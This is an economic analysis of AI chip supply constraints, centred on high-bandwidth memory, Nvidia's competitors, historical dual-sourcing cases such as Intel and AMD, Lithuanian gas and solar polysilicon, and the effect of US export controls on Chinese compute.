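Much of Google's advantage in 2025 came from the TPU v6e, its sixth-generation chip. A large model that fits in the memory of one B300 needs nine v6e chips, which have to exchange data. Google's next chip, the v7, needs more than twice as much memory as the v6e for the same peak speed. The v7 still gets about 40% more compute per gigabyte than the B300, but so does Nvidia's B200, which has the same 8-bit speed as the B300 and a third less memory. Nvidia could have raised the world's count of H100-equivalents by making more B200s, but it made B300s because customers wanted the memory.

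AMD's MI355X needs almost exactly as much memory as the B300, so each one made from memory that Nvidia would have used adds nothing to the total. Trainium2 needs more, so it lowers the total unless some of its memory comes from new capacity. The share of a rival's memory that has to be new for the rival to add any compute is:

1 – (memory per unit for Nvidia's chip ÷ memory per unit for the rival's chip)

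Compared with the B300, Trainium2 adds to the world's peak compute only if more than 21% of its memory (1 – 115 ÷ 146) comes from production that wouldn't otherwise exist. For AMD's MI455X against Nvidia's Rubin, the two companies' newest chips in 2026, the threshold is about 23% (1 – 33 ÷ 43). Each MI455X therefore reduces peak compute slightly if AMD's orders lead to no extra memory production, but increases it if at least a quarter of the chip's memory comes from production lines that wouldn't otherwise exist.

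These results cover peak speed only. The MI455X has 50% more memory than Rubin, which may let it serve more users at once, so buyers who need that may get more useful work from it. Both chips use HBM4, a newer type of memory that is harder to make than the HBM3E in the B300, so each gigabyte in their rows represents somewhat more of a scarce resource than a gigabyte in the B300's row.

Peak compute per gigabyte of memory differs much more between chip generations than between suppliers. Rubin chips provide about 3.5 times as much as B300s, and no rival comes close to that improvement over an Nvidia chip of the same age. If competition leads Nvidia to release its next generation a few months sooner, the earlier release could add more compute than the rivals' own chips do.

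### Samsung, Intel and new memory plants

Chip designers can also look for a second source for manufacturing. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips for other companies. In July 2025, Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract, running through 2033, to make Tesla's AI6 chip, and Tesla chose Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, for the work. Amazon and Intel announced in September 2024 that Intel would make a chip for Amazon's AI networks on its 18A process.

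Neither contract replaces TSMC for a leading data-centre accelerator. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits, so moving a large chip takes a major redesign, and the new foundry may produce more defective chips at first. The benefit of a second foundry is also limited while wafers are easier to get than memory, but it will grow if Rubin and its competitors use up TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity.

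A second source of packaging is easier to arrange because the processor can still come from TSMC. In CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, the processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. Intel's alternative, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two chips meet, so it doesn't need a silicon layer as large as the whole package. Amkor and SPIL offer further capacity. Analysts expected TSMC to reach 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier.

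Memory is the hardest input to find elsewhere, because only three manufacturers make it and all of them are sold out. Samsung could in principle supply a chip's processor, packaging and memory, but a customer who used it for all three would still compete with Nvidia for the memory. More supply therefore depends on new plants. The dates below come from the companies' 2024 and 2025 announcements and may have changed since.

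| Company | Project | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Memory plant in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung | P5 memory plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| SK Hynix | HBM packaging plant in Indiana | Second half of 2028 |

A new plant adds little supply in its first months because the manufacturer still has to install more machines, reduce defects and get each customer to approve its HBM. The Idaho plant is therefore unlikely to make much difference to accelerator production before 2028, which fits Epoch AI's expectation that the memory shortage will last through 2027. Until then, most growth in HBM has to come from existing plants, partly by converting lines that make ordinary memory for phones and computers.

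A few companies avoid the problem by designing chips that don't use HBM. The American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of an entire wafer and stores data in 44 gigabytes of memory on the processor itself. It still depends on TSMC for wafers, but it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, so its chips don't use up supplies of either that could go to Nvidia's. However, a large model has to be spread over many of these very expensive processors. The design best suits customers who will pay extra for fast answers.

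OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems by 2028. Nearly all of that should be additional compute, which is not true of most orders placed with Nvidia's larger rivals. But it is less than a twentieth of the 17 gigawatts that Nvidia's customers may need to power a single year's chips.

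## What earlier build-outs show about adding suppliers

In the mid-2000s, solar panel makers ran short of purified silicon, much as AI chip designers have run short of memory. Dozens of companies started making panels, but the shortage ended only when other companies started making silicon. Buyers of microprocessors, natural gas and gas turbines have also tried to depend less on a few suppliers, with mixed results. Something else was changing at the same time in each of these industries, so none of them isolates the effect of adding suppliers.

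### Intel's processors

In the 1970s, American computer makers often refused to design a chip into a machine unless at least two companies sold it. They took this rule from the armed forces, which had learned that early chips were unreliable and deliveries could fall short without warning. Chip companies complied partly for show. Jack Carsten, a former Intel senior vice president, says in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008) that they wanted second sources that would publish a data sheet for a part but never manage to ship it.

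Intel launched the 8086 in 1978 and arranged several second sources. Mostek, the American one, soon left to make Motorola's competing 68000, while Siemens and Fujitsu couldn't manufacture the 8086 even with Intel's help. IBM then chose the 8088, a version of the same processor that worked with cheaper supporting chips, for its first personal computer. IBM wanted a second source that could supply the chip, and in 1982 Intel signed an agreement with AMD.

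Former Intel executives disagree about how much second-sourcing mattered to the PC. Carsten remembers IBM's buyers threatening to use the 68000 unless Intel found another American supplier. Dave House, who took over Intel's microprocessor business in 1983, remembers the buyers getting involved only after the PC was selling unexpectedly well. House's account fits the dates better, because IBM launched the PC in August 1981, before Intel and AMD had signed. A working second source therefore can't have been necessary for the launch, though IBM may have relied on the promise of one. Intel's licence to AMD may have mattered more to other computer makers. Intel hoped it would persuade more of them to adopt the 8086 family, leaving Intel with a smaller share of a much larger market. Shepard later modelled the same effect.

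AMD paid cash and royalties for the rights to Intel's 8086. It was supposed to earn points toward the rights to later processors by designing supporting chips for Intel, with more points for more complicated designs. Intel couldn't set the specifications, so AMD had a reason to design large, complicated chips when Intel wanted small, cheap ones. When the next two processors, the 186 and 286, were ready, AMD still hadn't produced anything Intel wanted, so Intel had to lend it the points to get them.

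Intel ended the arrangement with the 386, which came out in 1985. House asked Intel's engineers whether they would use AMD's designs for free, and they said no. Carsten still wanted to give AMD the 386, but Andy Grove, then Intel's president, sided with House. Tom Dunlap, Intel's former general counsel, recalls that AMD had also turned down an offer in 1985, when the 386 was not yet selling well. According to the historian Richard Tedlow, cited in Microprocessor Report, the 386 ended Intel's second-source partnerships. Intel also won a ruling that copyright covered the code built into its processors, which made unlicensed copies much harder to produce.

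Customers still wanted protection against a factory failure, so Intel made the 386 in two of its own plants and called this an internal second source. Intel could also use factory space that had been making memory chips. Tech Monitor reported during the dispute that even AMD accepted that Intel had enough capacity to make the 386 on its own. Accounts of IBM's position differ. The Intel executives say IBM gave up its licence because it was designing its own version of the 286, while Vice's *The subtext of the trademark battle over Intel's numbers* quotes an Intel statement that IBM could make part of what it needed.

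PC adoption did not visibly slow. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 8% of American households had a computer in 1984, 15% in 1989 and 23% in 1993. Ownership rose by about 1.4 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1989, the period in which the 386 launched, and by about 2 points a year from 1989 to 1993. This is a rough test, since companies bought most of the early 386 machines and AMD was back in the market for the last two years of the second period.

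Losing the second source did little harm for three reasons. Buyers who found the 386 too expensive could still get a 286 from several companies. The processor was also a small part of a computer's price. Intel launched the 386 at $299, and the first major PC to use it, Compaq's Deskpro 386 of 1986, cost $6,499, so halving the processor's price would have made the computer about 2% cheaper. PC makers also competed hard with each other, and Compaq released a 386 PC before IBM, which was busy with its own chip.

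The return of competition seems to have affected Intel more than the lack of it had affected PC sales. In March 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *AMD Wins Court Fight to Use of ‘386’ on Intel Chip Clone* put Intel's revenue from the 386 at up to $1 billion a year and reported that AMD was about to ship its own version. The next month Intel launched the 486SX, a cheaper version of its newest processor. Intel must have started work on the 486SX well before then, but it had long known that AMD would become a competitor.

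### Lithuania's gas terminal

Until 2014, Lithuania bought all its natural gas by pipeline from Russia's Gazprom. It then leased a ship called *Independence*, which turns liquefied natural gas (LNG) from tankers back into gas. The Moscow Times' *Lithuania Curbs Russian Energy Dependence With Floating LNG Terminal* reports that the ship could replace all 2.7 billion cubic metres that the country was getting from Russia each year.

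Gazprom cut its gas price for Lithuania more than seven months before customers there received any liquefied natural gas (LNG) from other suppliers. Lithuania announced the cut on 8 May 2014, while it was still negotiating with LNG suppliers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gazprom cuts gas price for Lithuania amid new LNG supplies*. The first LNG cargo arrived on 28 October, and Natural Gas World's *Lithuania's Independence* dates the first commercial gas in the Lithuanian grid to 23 December.

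A 20% discount would cut the old price of $488 per thousand cubic metres to about $390. In early 2014, Lithuania was paying 36% more than the average German border price, according to NIB's *Klaipeda LNG terminal*. If that gap applied to the $488 price, Germany was paying about $359, and the discount removed about three quarters of the difference.

The discount was also larger than the terminal's annual cost. Saving $98 per thousand cubic metres on 2.7 billion cubic metres comes to $264 million a year, or about €190 million at the exchange rate of the time. In bne IntelliNews' *Lithuania seeks to steady political gas ship*, the terminal's operator gives a similar figure of €200 million, compared with running costs of €60 million to €70 million. Concordiam's *Reducing Energy Reliance* puts the annual charge to consumers higher, at €108 million, which the discount would still cover.

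*Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (Gehrig and Stenbacka, 2023) explains why a terminal can be worth building even if no tanker ever uses it. Its example is Germany and the Nord Stream pipelines, but the reasoning also fits Lithuania. Suppose a company turns gas into a product. Its customers would take 100 units if the product were free, and one fewer for each $1 added to the price. Making each unit of the product requires one unit of gas, which costs the pipeline supplier $20 to produce.

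| | No terminal | Terminal gives access to gas at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Price the pipeline supplier charges | $60 | $40 |
| Gas the company buys | 20 units | 30 units |
| Company's profit, before the cost of the terminal | $400 | $900 |
| Pipeline supplier's profit | $800 | $600 |

The supplier matches the outside price to keep the business, so the company never has to buy LNG. The terminal is still worth up to $500 a period to the company, because without it the price would go back to $60. The company also buys 50% more gas, which it can do only because the supplier has more to sell.

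Other pressures on Gazprom could explain part of the discount. Lithuania was suing it in Stockholm, claiming it had overcharged since 2004, and had forced it to accept the break-up of the national gas company, in which Gazprom owned a large stake. Negotiations over that stake were still under way when OSW (2014) described the dispute. The European Commission had been investigating Gazprom's prices in the region since 2012, and Gazprom was also giving discounts to other European customers. In Interfax Energy's *LNG is Lithuania's bargaining chip*, former prime minister Andrius Kubilius credits the decision to build the terminal, but his own government made that decision.

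The terminal probably deserves a good part of the credit, because it threatened Gazprom with the loss of the whole Lithuanian market. Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas, and the ship could handle more gas than Lithuania used. Gazprom could see both facts before the first tanker arrived. It also had plenty of gas and no better customer for Lithuania's share.

Lithuania's gas consumption fell to about 2.3 billion cubic metres a year despite cheaper gas, partly because heating plants were switching to wood. The new supplier later cut its price too, from €27–30 per megawatt-hour to an estimated €16–20, according to MarineLink's *Statoil's LNG Price for Lithuania to Fall by a Third*. World energy prices had fallen sharply by then, so it is hard to say how much of this second cut came from having two suppliers.

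### Gas turbines

Data-centre builders want gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive a generator, partly because they can provide power without a grid connection. Buyers can choose between three large manufacturers, but all three have orders stretching to about 2030. The table shows their position in mid-2026, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*.

| Manufacturer | Firm orders | Reserved production | Planned expansion |
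|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 63 GW | From 20 GW a year to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 26 GW | From about 35 large turbines in fiscal 2026 to more than 50 in fiscal 2028 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35 GW (large turbines) | – | At least 30% more shipments by fiscal 2028 |

At 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would need almost six years to make everything it had under contract. It also expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% above the 2025 level, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that turbines will cost three times as much at the end of 2027 as in 2019. Wood Mackenzie counted 110 gigawatts of orders at the end of 2025, when factories could make only 60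 to 70 gigawatts a year.

Gas turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand partly because they remember the collapse that followed their last boom. Around 2000, investors responded to the deregulation of American electricity by ordering far more gas plants than the country needed. Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025) puts the value of turbine production at $32 billion at the peak and $8 billion in 2003. Manufacturers were left with cancelled orders, unsold turbines and empty factories, and they laid off many of their workers.

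*Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom* (McDonnell, 2025) reports interviews with executives who feared a repeat. Bill Newsom, who runs Mitsubishi's turbine business in the Americas, expected technology companies to order turbines they would never need, just to keep a place in the queue. Mitsubishi planned to raise production by about 30%, less than it needed to fill its orders. Tim Holt of Siemens Energy said that none of the big manufacturers had announced a new factory. His company was still recovering from expensive breakdowns in its wind turbines, which it blamed on expanding too quickly.

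Turbine manufacturers hesitated to expand because the shortage might end before a new production line paid for itself. Suppose a line costs $500 million, takes three years to build and then earns $200 million a year for as long as turbines are scarce. The company gets its money back only if the shortage lasts five and a half years from the start of construction. This is harder to judge when there are several manufacturers, because each knows that the others could end the shortage sooner by expanding.

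Even a confident manufacturer can't expand quickly. The hottest parts of a turbine are specialised metal castings that few companies can make, and the industry lost many skilled workers during the lean years. GE Vernova started hiring and training people about a year before its last increase in output. The castings and forgings for its 2028 increase will arrive in 2027.

The companies have become more willing to expand since McDonnell's interviews. GE Vernova now plans to raise output by half by 2030, and Mitsubishi is considering doubling its shipments from their fiscal 2024 level. GE Vernova is funding its expansion with customers' down payments, whereas Lucent lent money to its telephone-company customers. Newsom said in 2025 that long-term contracts would make it easier to expand. Down payments reduce the manufacturer's risk further, because it keeps some money even if the customer cancels.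 Even so, Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects the industry's capacity to grow by only about 30% by 2030.

Smaller turbine manufacturers have entered the US market, but only on a small scale so far. Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning after more than 30 years with an order for eight turbines, totalling about 624 megawatts, for a data-centre project in Texas. That is little more than 1% of the 51 gigawatts of heavy-duty turbines that American buyers ordered in 2025. The smaller manufacturers won orders because the large ones were fully booked. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, doubts that the newcomers will change the market permanently.

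The big three may also be holding back to keep prices high. Bruch told investors that Siemens Energy puts "value over volume", and Mitsubishi says it is choosing its projects carefully. Outsiders would find this hard to tell apart from fear of another collapse, since both lead to slow expansion and high prices. GE Vernova's plans suggest that restraint is only part of the explanation. Utility Dive quotes an industry expert who considers today's demand better founded than the early-2000s boom but still sees a risk in expanding, because nobody can guarantee that demand will last.

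### Solar silicon

Most solar panels contain polysilicon, which is very pure silicon. Factories make it by turning impure silicon into a gas, distilling the gas and letting the silicon settle on hot rods. In the early 2000s, about seven companies in the United States, Germany and Japan made nearly all the world's supply, mainly for computer chips. Solar companies were minor customers that often bought what the chip industry didn't want.

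Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity and made the terms more generous in 2004, so demand for panels rose sharply. The producers of the silicon used in panels were slow to add capacity. They had expanded for a chip boom in the 1990s and been left with idle plants, and a new plant could cost up to $1 billion and take two or three years to build. The spot price of polysilicon, the price for immediate delivery, rose from about $30 a kilogram in 2004 to more than $400 in 2008.

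Most of the companies that entered the industry during the shortage made cells and panels at first. A panel factory was cheaper and quicker to build than a silicon plant. These newcomers mostly competed for the same silicon and pushed up its price. World solar installations nearly doubled in 2004, to about 1.1 gigawatts, but grew by only about 10% in 2006.

Supply caught up when new producers entered at the scarce stage. China's GCL-Poly began making polysilicon in 2007 and South Korea's OCI followed in 2008, while established producers such as Hemlock in the United States and Wacker in Germany built large new plants. World output rose from about 30,000 tonnes in 2005 to more than 200,000 in 2011. The spot price fell below $60 per kilogram by the end of 2009 and to about $30 by the end of 2011.

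Solar panel prices fell from about $4 a watt in 2008 to about $1 at the end of 2011, and annual installations rose from under 7 gigawatts to about 30. Cheaper silicon explains only part of the price drop. Most manufacturers bought silicon under long contracts, at prices far below the spot peak of about $400 a kilogram. A panel needed roughly 10 grams of silicon per watt in 2008, so at a contract price of $70 a kilogram, the silicon cost about 70 cents a watt. Even free silicon would have accounted for less than a quarter of the $3 drop.

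The rest came from larger factories, better manufacturing and lower profits. While silicon was scarce, any company that had some could sell every panel it made. When the shortage ended, the many panel makers had to compete on price. The companies that had entered during the shortage therefore helped lower prices, but only after others had increased the supply of silicon.

Subsidies also strongly affected the timing. Installations more than doubled in 2008, when silicon was still expensive, because Spanish developers rushed to qualify for a generous scheme. In 2009, Spain restricted the scheme and the financial crisis made borrowing harder. Installations then grew by only about 10%, even though silicon prices had collapsed. Chinese banks and local governments also lent to new producers on easy terms, which helped them build faster.

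Over the whole period, new silicon supply changed the growth rate less than the price collapse might suggest. Installations grew by about 57% a year from 2004 to 2008 and about 65% a year from 2008 to 2011. But growing that fast from the higher 2008 level took far more silicon, and without the new plants the industry would have had to slow down or find ways to use much less.

Solar manufacturers also cut thinner wafers and made more efficient cells, so they needed less silicon for each watt. The American company First Solar avoided polysilicon by using cadmium telluride, and became the world's largest panel maker in 2009. Cerebras is in a similar position because its AI processors don't need high-bandwidth memory.

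Companies that had committed at the top of the market lost heavily. Panel makers had signed multi-year contracts for silicon at fixed prices, often with large advance payments that helped finance the new plants. When the price fell, they were paying much more than competitors who bought on the spot market. In 2016, a US court ordered a subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld to pay the silicon supplier Hemlock nearly $800 million for breach of contract. Hemlock had losses too. In 2014 it abandoned a $1.2 billion plant in Tennessee that had never begun commercial production.

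### When more suppliers led to more building

| Case | Suppliers and what changed | Price | Investment and pace | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | Intel licensed AMD in 1982, but kept the 386 from it in 1985. AMD sold its own version from 1991 | Intel launched a cheaper 486 as AMD returned | PC ownership kept rising throughout | Older chips were still available, and processors were a small part of a PC's price |
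| Lithuanian gas | Gazprom was the only supplier until an LNG terminal opened in 2014 | Fell by 20% or more before the terminal opened | Gas use fell | Lawsuits, EU investigation, discounts elsewhere in Europe |
| Gas turbines | Three large manufacturers, with small ones entering from 2026 | Rising steeply | Slow expansion, now speeding up | Skilled labour and castings, possible restraint by manufacturers |
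| Solar silicon | About seven producers until new ones entered from 2007 | Silicon fell by more than 90% from its peak | Installations more than quadrupled in three years | Subsidies, cheap credit, better manufacturing |

Solar is the only one of the four cases where new suppliers clearly led to much more building. They produced the input that was limiting the industry, and they entered when customers and lenders were willing to take on much of the risk. Governments had also promised solar developers a fixed price for their electricity, so each fall in panel prices made more projects profitable. Lithuania had no similar reason to burn more gas when gas became cheaper.

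A second supplier can lower the price before it delivers anything, as Lithuania found, but only if the main supplier fears being left with unsold goods. Turbine manufacturers do not have that fear in 2026. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy both have long queues, so a buyer who left GE Vernova for Siemens Energy would lose its place in one queue and still have to wait in the other.

Nvidia's position in late 2026 is closer to GE Vernova's than to Gazprom's. Memory makers have much the same reason for caution as turbine makers, since memory prices collapsed in 2023. By that comparison, memory supply will grow faster if customers pay in advance than if another company designs an accelerator.

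### Where AI chips differ

AI chips are harder to replace than the products in these cases. Moving from Nvidia chips to TPUs means reworking software, whereas AMD's 8086 ran the same programs as Intel's and Norwegian gas needed no new boilers. Turbine buyers are instead tied to their supplier by service contracts, which now last 17 years on average at Siemens Energy.

Nvidia also can't reassure its customers the way Intel did. Intel owned its factories and could make the 386 in a second one, while Nvidia would first have to find another foundry that could make the same design.

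A turbine can run for decades, while an AI accelerator may be worth replacing after three to seven years, so chip buyers can reconsider their supplier much more often. A rival that misses one generation can compete for the next. But a delay also costs more when the product loses value quickly. Memory plants last through many generations of chips, so the companies that build them still face the same long-term risk as the turbine makers.

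Nvidia's largest customers are also its rivals, which was less true of the other industries. IBM is the nearest precedent. It bought Intel's processors, had a licence to make them and tried to build a better 286 for its own machines. The project failed, and Compaq took the lead with the 386 that IBM had passed over. Google, by contrast, has succeeded with its own chips, and its TPUs already provide most of its AI compute.

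For other buyers, however, a supplier that uses its own product is less dependable than one that only sells it. Norway's Statoil had little reason to keep its gas at home when Lithuania wanted to buy it. But if TPUs are scarce, Google can first use them to train Gemini and serve its own customers, so a rival lab such as OpenAI may struggle to get TPUs just when it most needs an alternative to Nvidia.

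## What happens when the main supplier is cut off

Since 2022, Chinese AI companies have had to look for alternatives to Nvidia, whether or not good ones existed. US rules stopped them from buying Nvidia's best chips, and the Chinese government later blocked most of what the US still allowed. British mobile operators faced a similar problem in 2020, when their government ordered them to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks. The remaining suppliers met demand much better in Britain than in China.

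### US and Chinese limits on Nvidia

The US first restricted finished chips and the machines for making them, and later added high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia sells them slower versions, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | US tightens both sets of rules | They lose the A800 and H800, and from February 2024 buy the much weaker H20 |
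| December 2024 | US restricts HBM | They fall back on stockpiles |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Legal sales stop |
| July 2025 | US allows the H20 again, but China then restricts imports | Sales do not recover |
| January 2026 | US agrees to consider H200 exports case by case | Beijing holds back most deliveries |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China, and the US restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Renting Nvidia chips abroad becomes harder |

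The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) made the January 2026 change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), whose conditions limited shipments of each chip to China to half of what American customers received. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

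Those 600,000 chips have about two thirds as much computing capacity as all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Beijing's refusal still makes sense as protection against another cutoff, because Washington had already blocked three Nvidia products that Chinese companies had built on. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. China's loss of Nvidia chips from mid-2025 was therefore partly its own choice.

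### What Huawei and others could make

Huawei made about 450,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026, with a total capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. The type of memory Huawei could get decided which chips it made:

| Ascend chip, 2026 | Memory | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
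|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Huawei's computing output grew more slowly than its chip count because an Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, while the older 910C counts as about 0.8. If the 2025 chips were split between models as SemiAnalysis estimated, they equaled roughly 570,000 H100s. Huawei's 2026 output would then be about 55% higher, whereas Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

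The newer chip is weaker partly because Huawei lost access to TSMC. Many of the processors in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, including about $500 million of wafers ordered through another company, Sophgo. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. If defects fall at random on a wafer, then:

share of processors that work = e^(–defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Huawei made the processors in the 950 smaller than those in the 910C (400 mm² rather than 665 mm²), giving up speed per chip to get more chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone processors measuring 137 mm² work. At the same defect rate, 35% of processors the size of the 950's would work, compared with only 18% at the size of the 910C's. A wafer also holds more of the smaller processors, so it would produce over three times as many working ones.

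Memory is the tighter limit. In the last months of 2024, just before the US controls took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each Huawei 910C needs eight, so that was enough for well over a million chips even after packaging losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding HBM production quickly from a very low base. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

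Other Chinese chip designers are much smaller than Huawei and compete with it for the same memory. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up from an estimated 142,000 in 2025, but that only about a fifth of its main processors worked. Its Siyuan 590 has roughly a third of an H100's computing capacity, so Cambricon's 2025 output was probably below 50,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese designers together in 2026.

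### Losing Nvidia and losing memory

A ban on Nvidia alone would have hurt China much less than the combination of controls did. In 2026, Nvidia uses 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make about 23 million H100-equivalents, and it gets about 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei does. At these rates, if Huawei could still buy a tenth of the world's HBM, it could make about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, provided SMIC could supply the processors. With Chinese HBM, it can make only 120,000.

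That tenth would produce about 4.4 million H100-equivalents if it were used in Nvidia's chips. So while memory is scarce, keeping it from Huawei lowers China's compute but raises the world's total peak compute, because Nvidia gets more peak compute from the same memory.

The limits on chipmaking tools will matter more later. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China's direct imports of American tools fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, but Chinese companies bought other American tools through Southeast Asia. They can't get the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei by 2028, down from 73 times, counting only Chinese HBM for Huawei.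 But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from 2.7 times to nine times.

Measuring only peak speed also understates what China lost when Nvidia's H20 was banned. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with a total capacity of only 220,000 H100-equivalents by peak speed. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which helps with inference. At about $12,000 each, $18 billion bought about 1.5 million H20s, with as much bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. Huawei's entire 2026 output has the bandwidth of about 1.2 million H100s.

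### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese accelerators have replaced Nvidia's more successfully for inference than for training. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* describes real competition in inference but finds domestic chips inadequate for training. In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

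Training on Ascend is possible, though. In 2025, Huawei's researchers described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. Huawei knows its own chips better than a customer would, so this is closer to Google training Gemini on TPUs than to an outside lab switching supplier. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

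Most leading Chinese labs still seem to train on Nvidia chips when they can get them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell systems, possibly in data centres outside China. This is hard to verify because a lab that used banned chips would want to hide it. If it is true, the quality of Chinese models is weak evidence of how well Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's.

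### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method starts from reported cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling brings that to about 530,000. The other method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. Both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

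Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. Nobody knows how many they rented, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end of that range is as large as the central estimate for smuggling.

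The new American rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the equivalent of only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

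The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. That is roughly four to five times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026, so China may have replaced more of the Nvidia chips it couldn't import by using foreign data centres than by using Huawei's chips. Nvidia doesn't expect its total revenue to suffer, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

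### Chinese compute and spending

China's compute kept growing, but much more slowly than America's. If the smuggled chips were a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Domestic production of 1.1 million in 2026 would increase that by 55%. Nvidia's licensed sales add less. The $2.4 billion it sold to China in the quarter to October would be about 95,000 H200s, at roughly $25,000 each.

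The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone was due to add 23 million in 2026. If the US gets 72% of those, its average share since 2022, American compute will more than double even without new chips from Google and Amazon. China's share over the same period was about 10%. By Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling.

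CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips would also have more than doubled China's stock of computing power, so access to Nvidia would have greatly increased China's compute growth in 2026 if Beijing had accepted them.

Some Chinese spending fell because companies couldn't get chips. Tencent's capital spending was 24% lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and its managers told investors that the annual total would be below plan because of limited chip supply. Other spending moved to domestic suppliers. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba,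 ByteDance and Tencent. That $4.5 billion increase is much less than Chinese companies had been spending on H20s.

American companies also started with far larger budgets. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to invest 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion, in 2026. Amazon expects to spend almost ten times as much. Chip controls can't explain all of that gap, because American cloud companies have much larger revenues.

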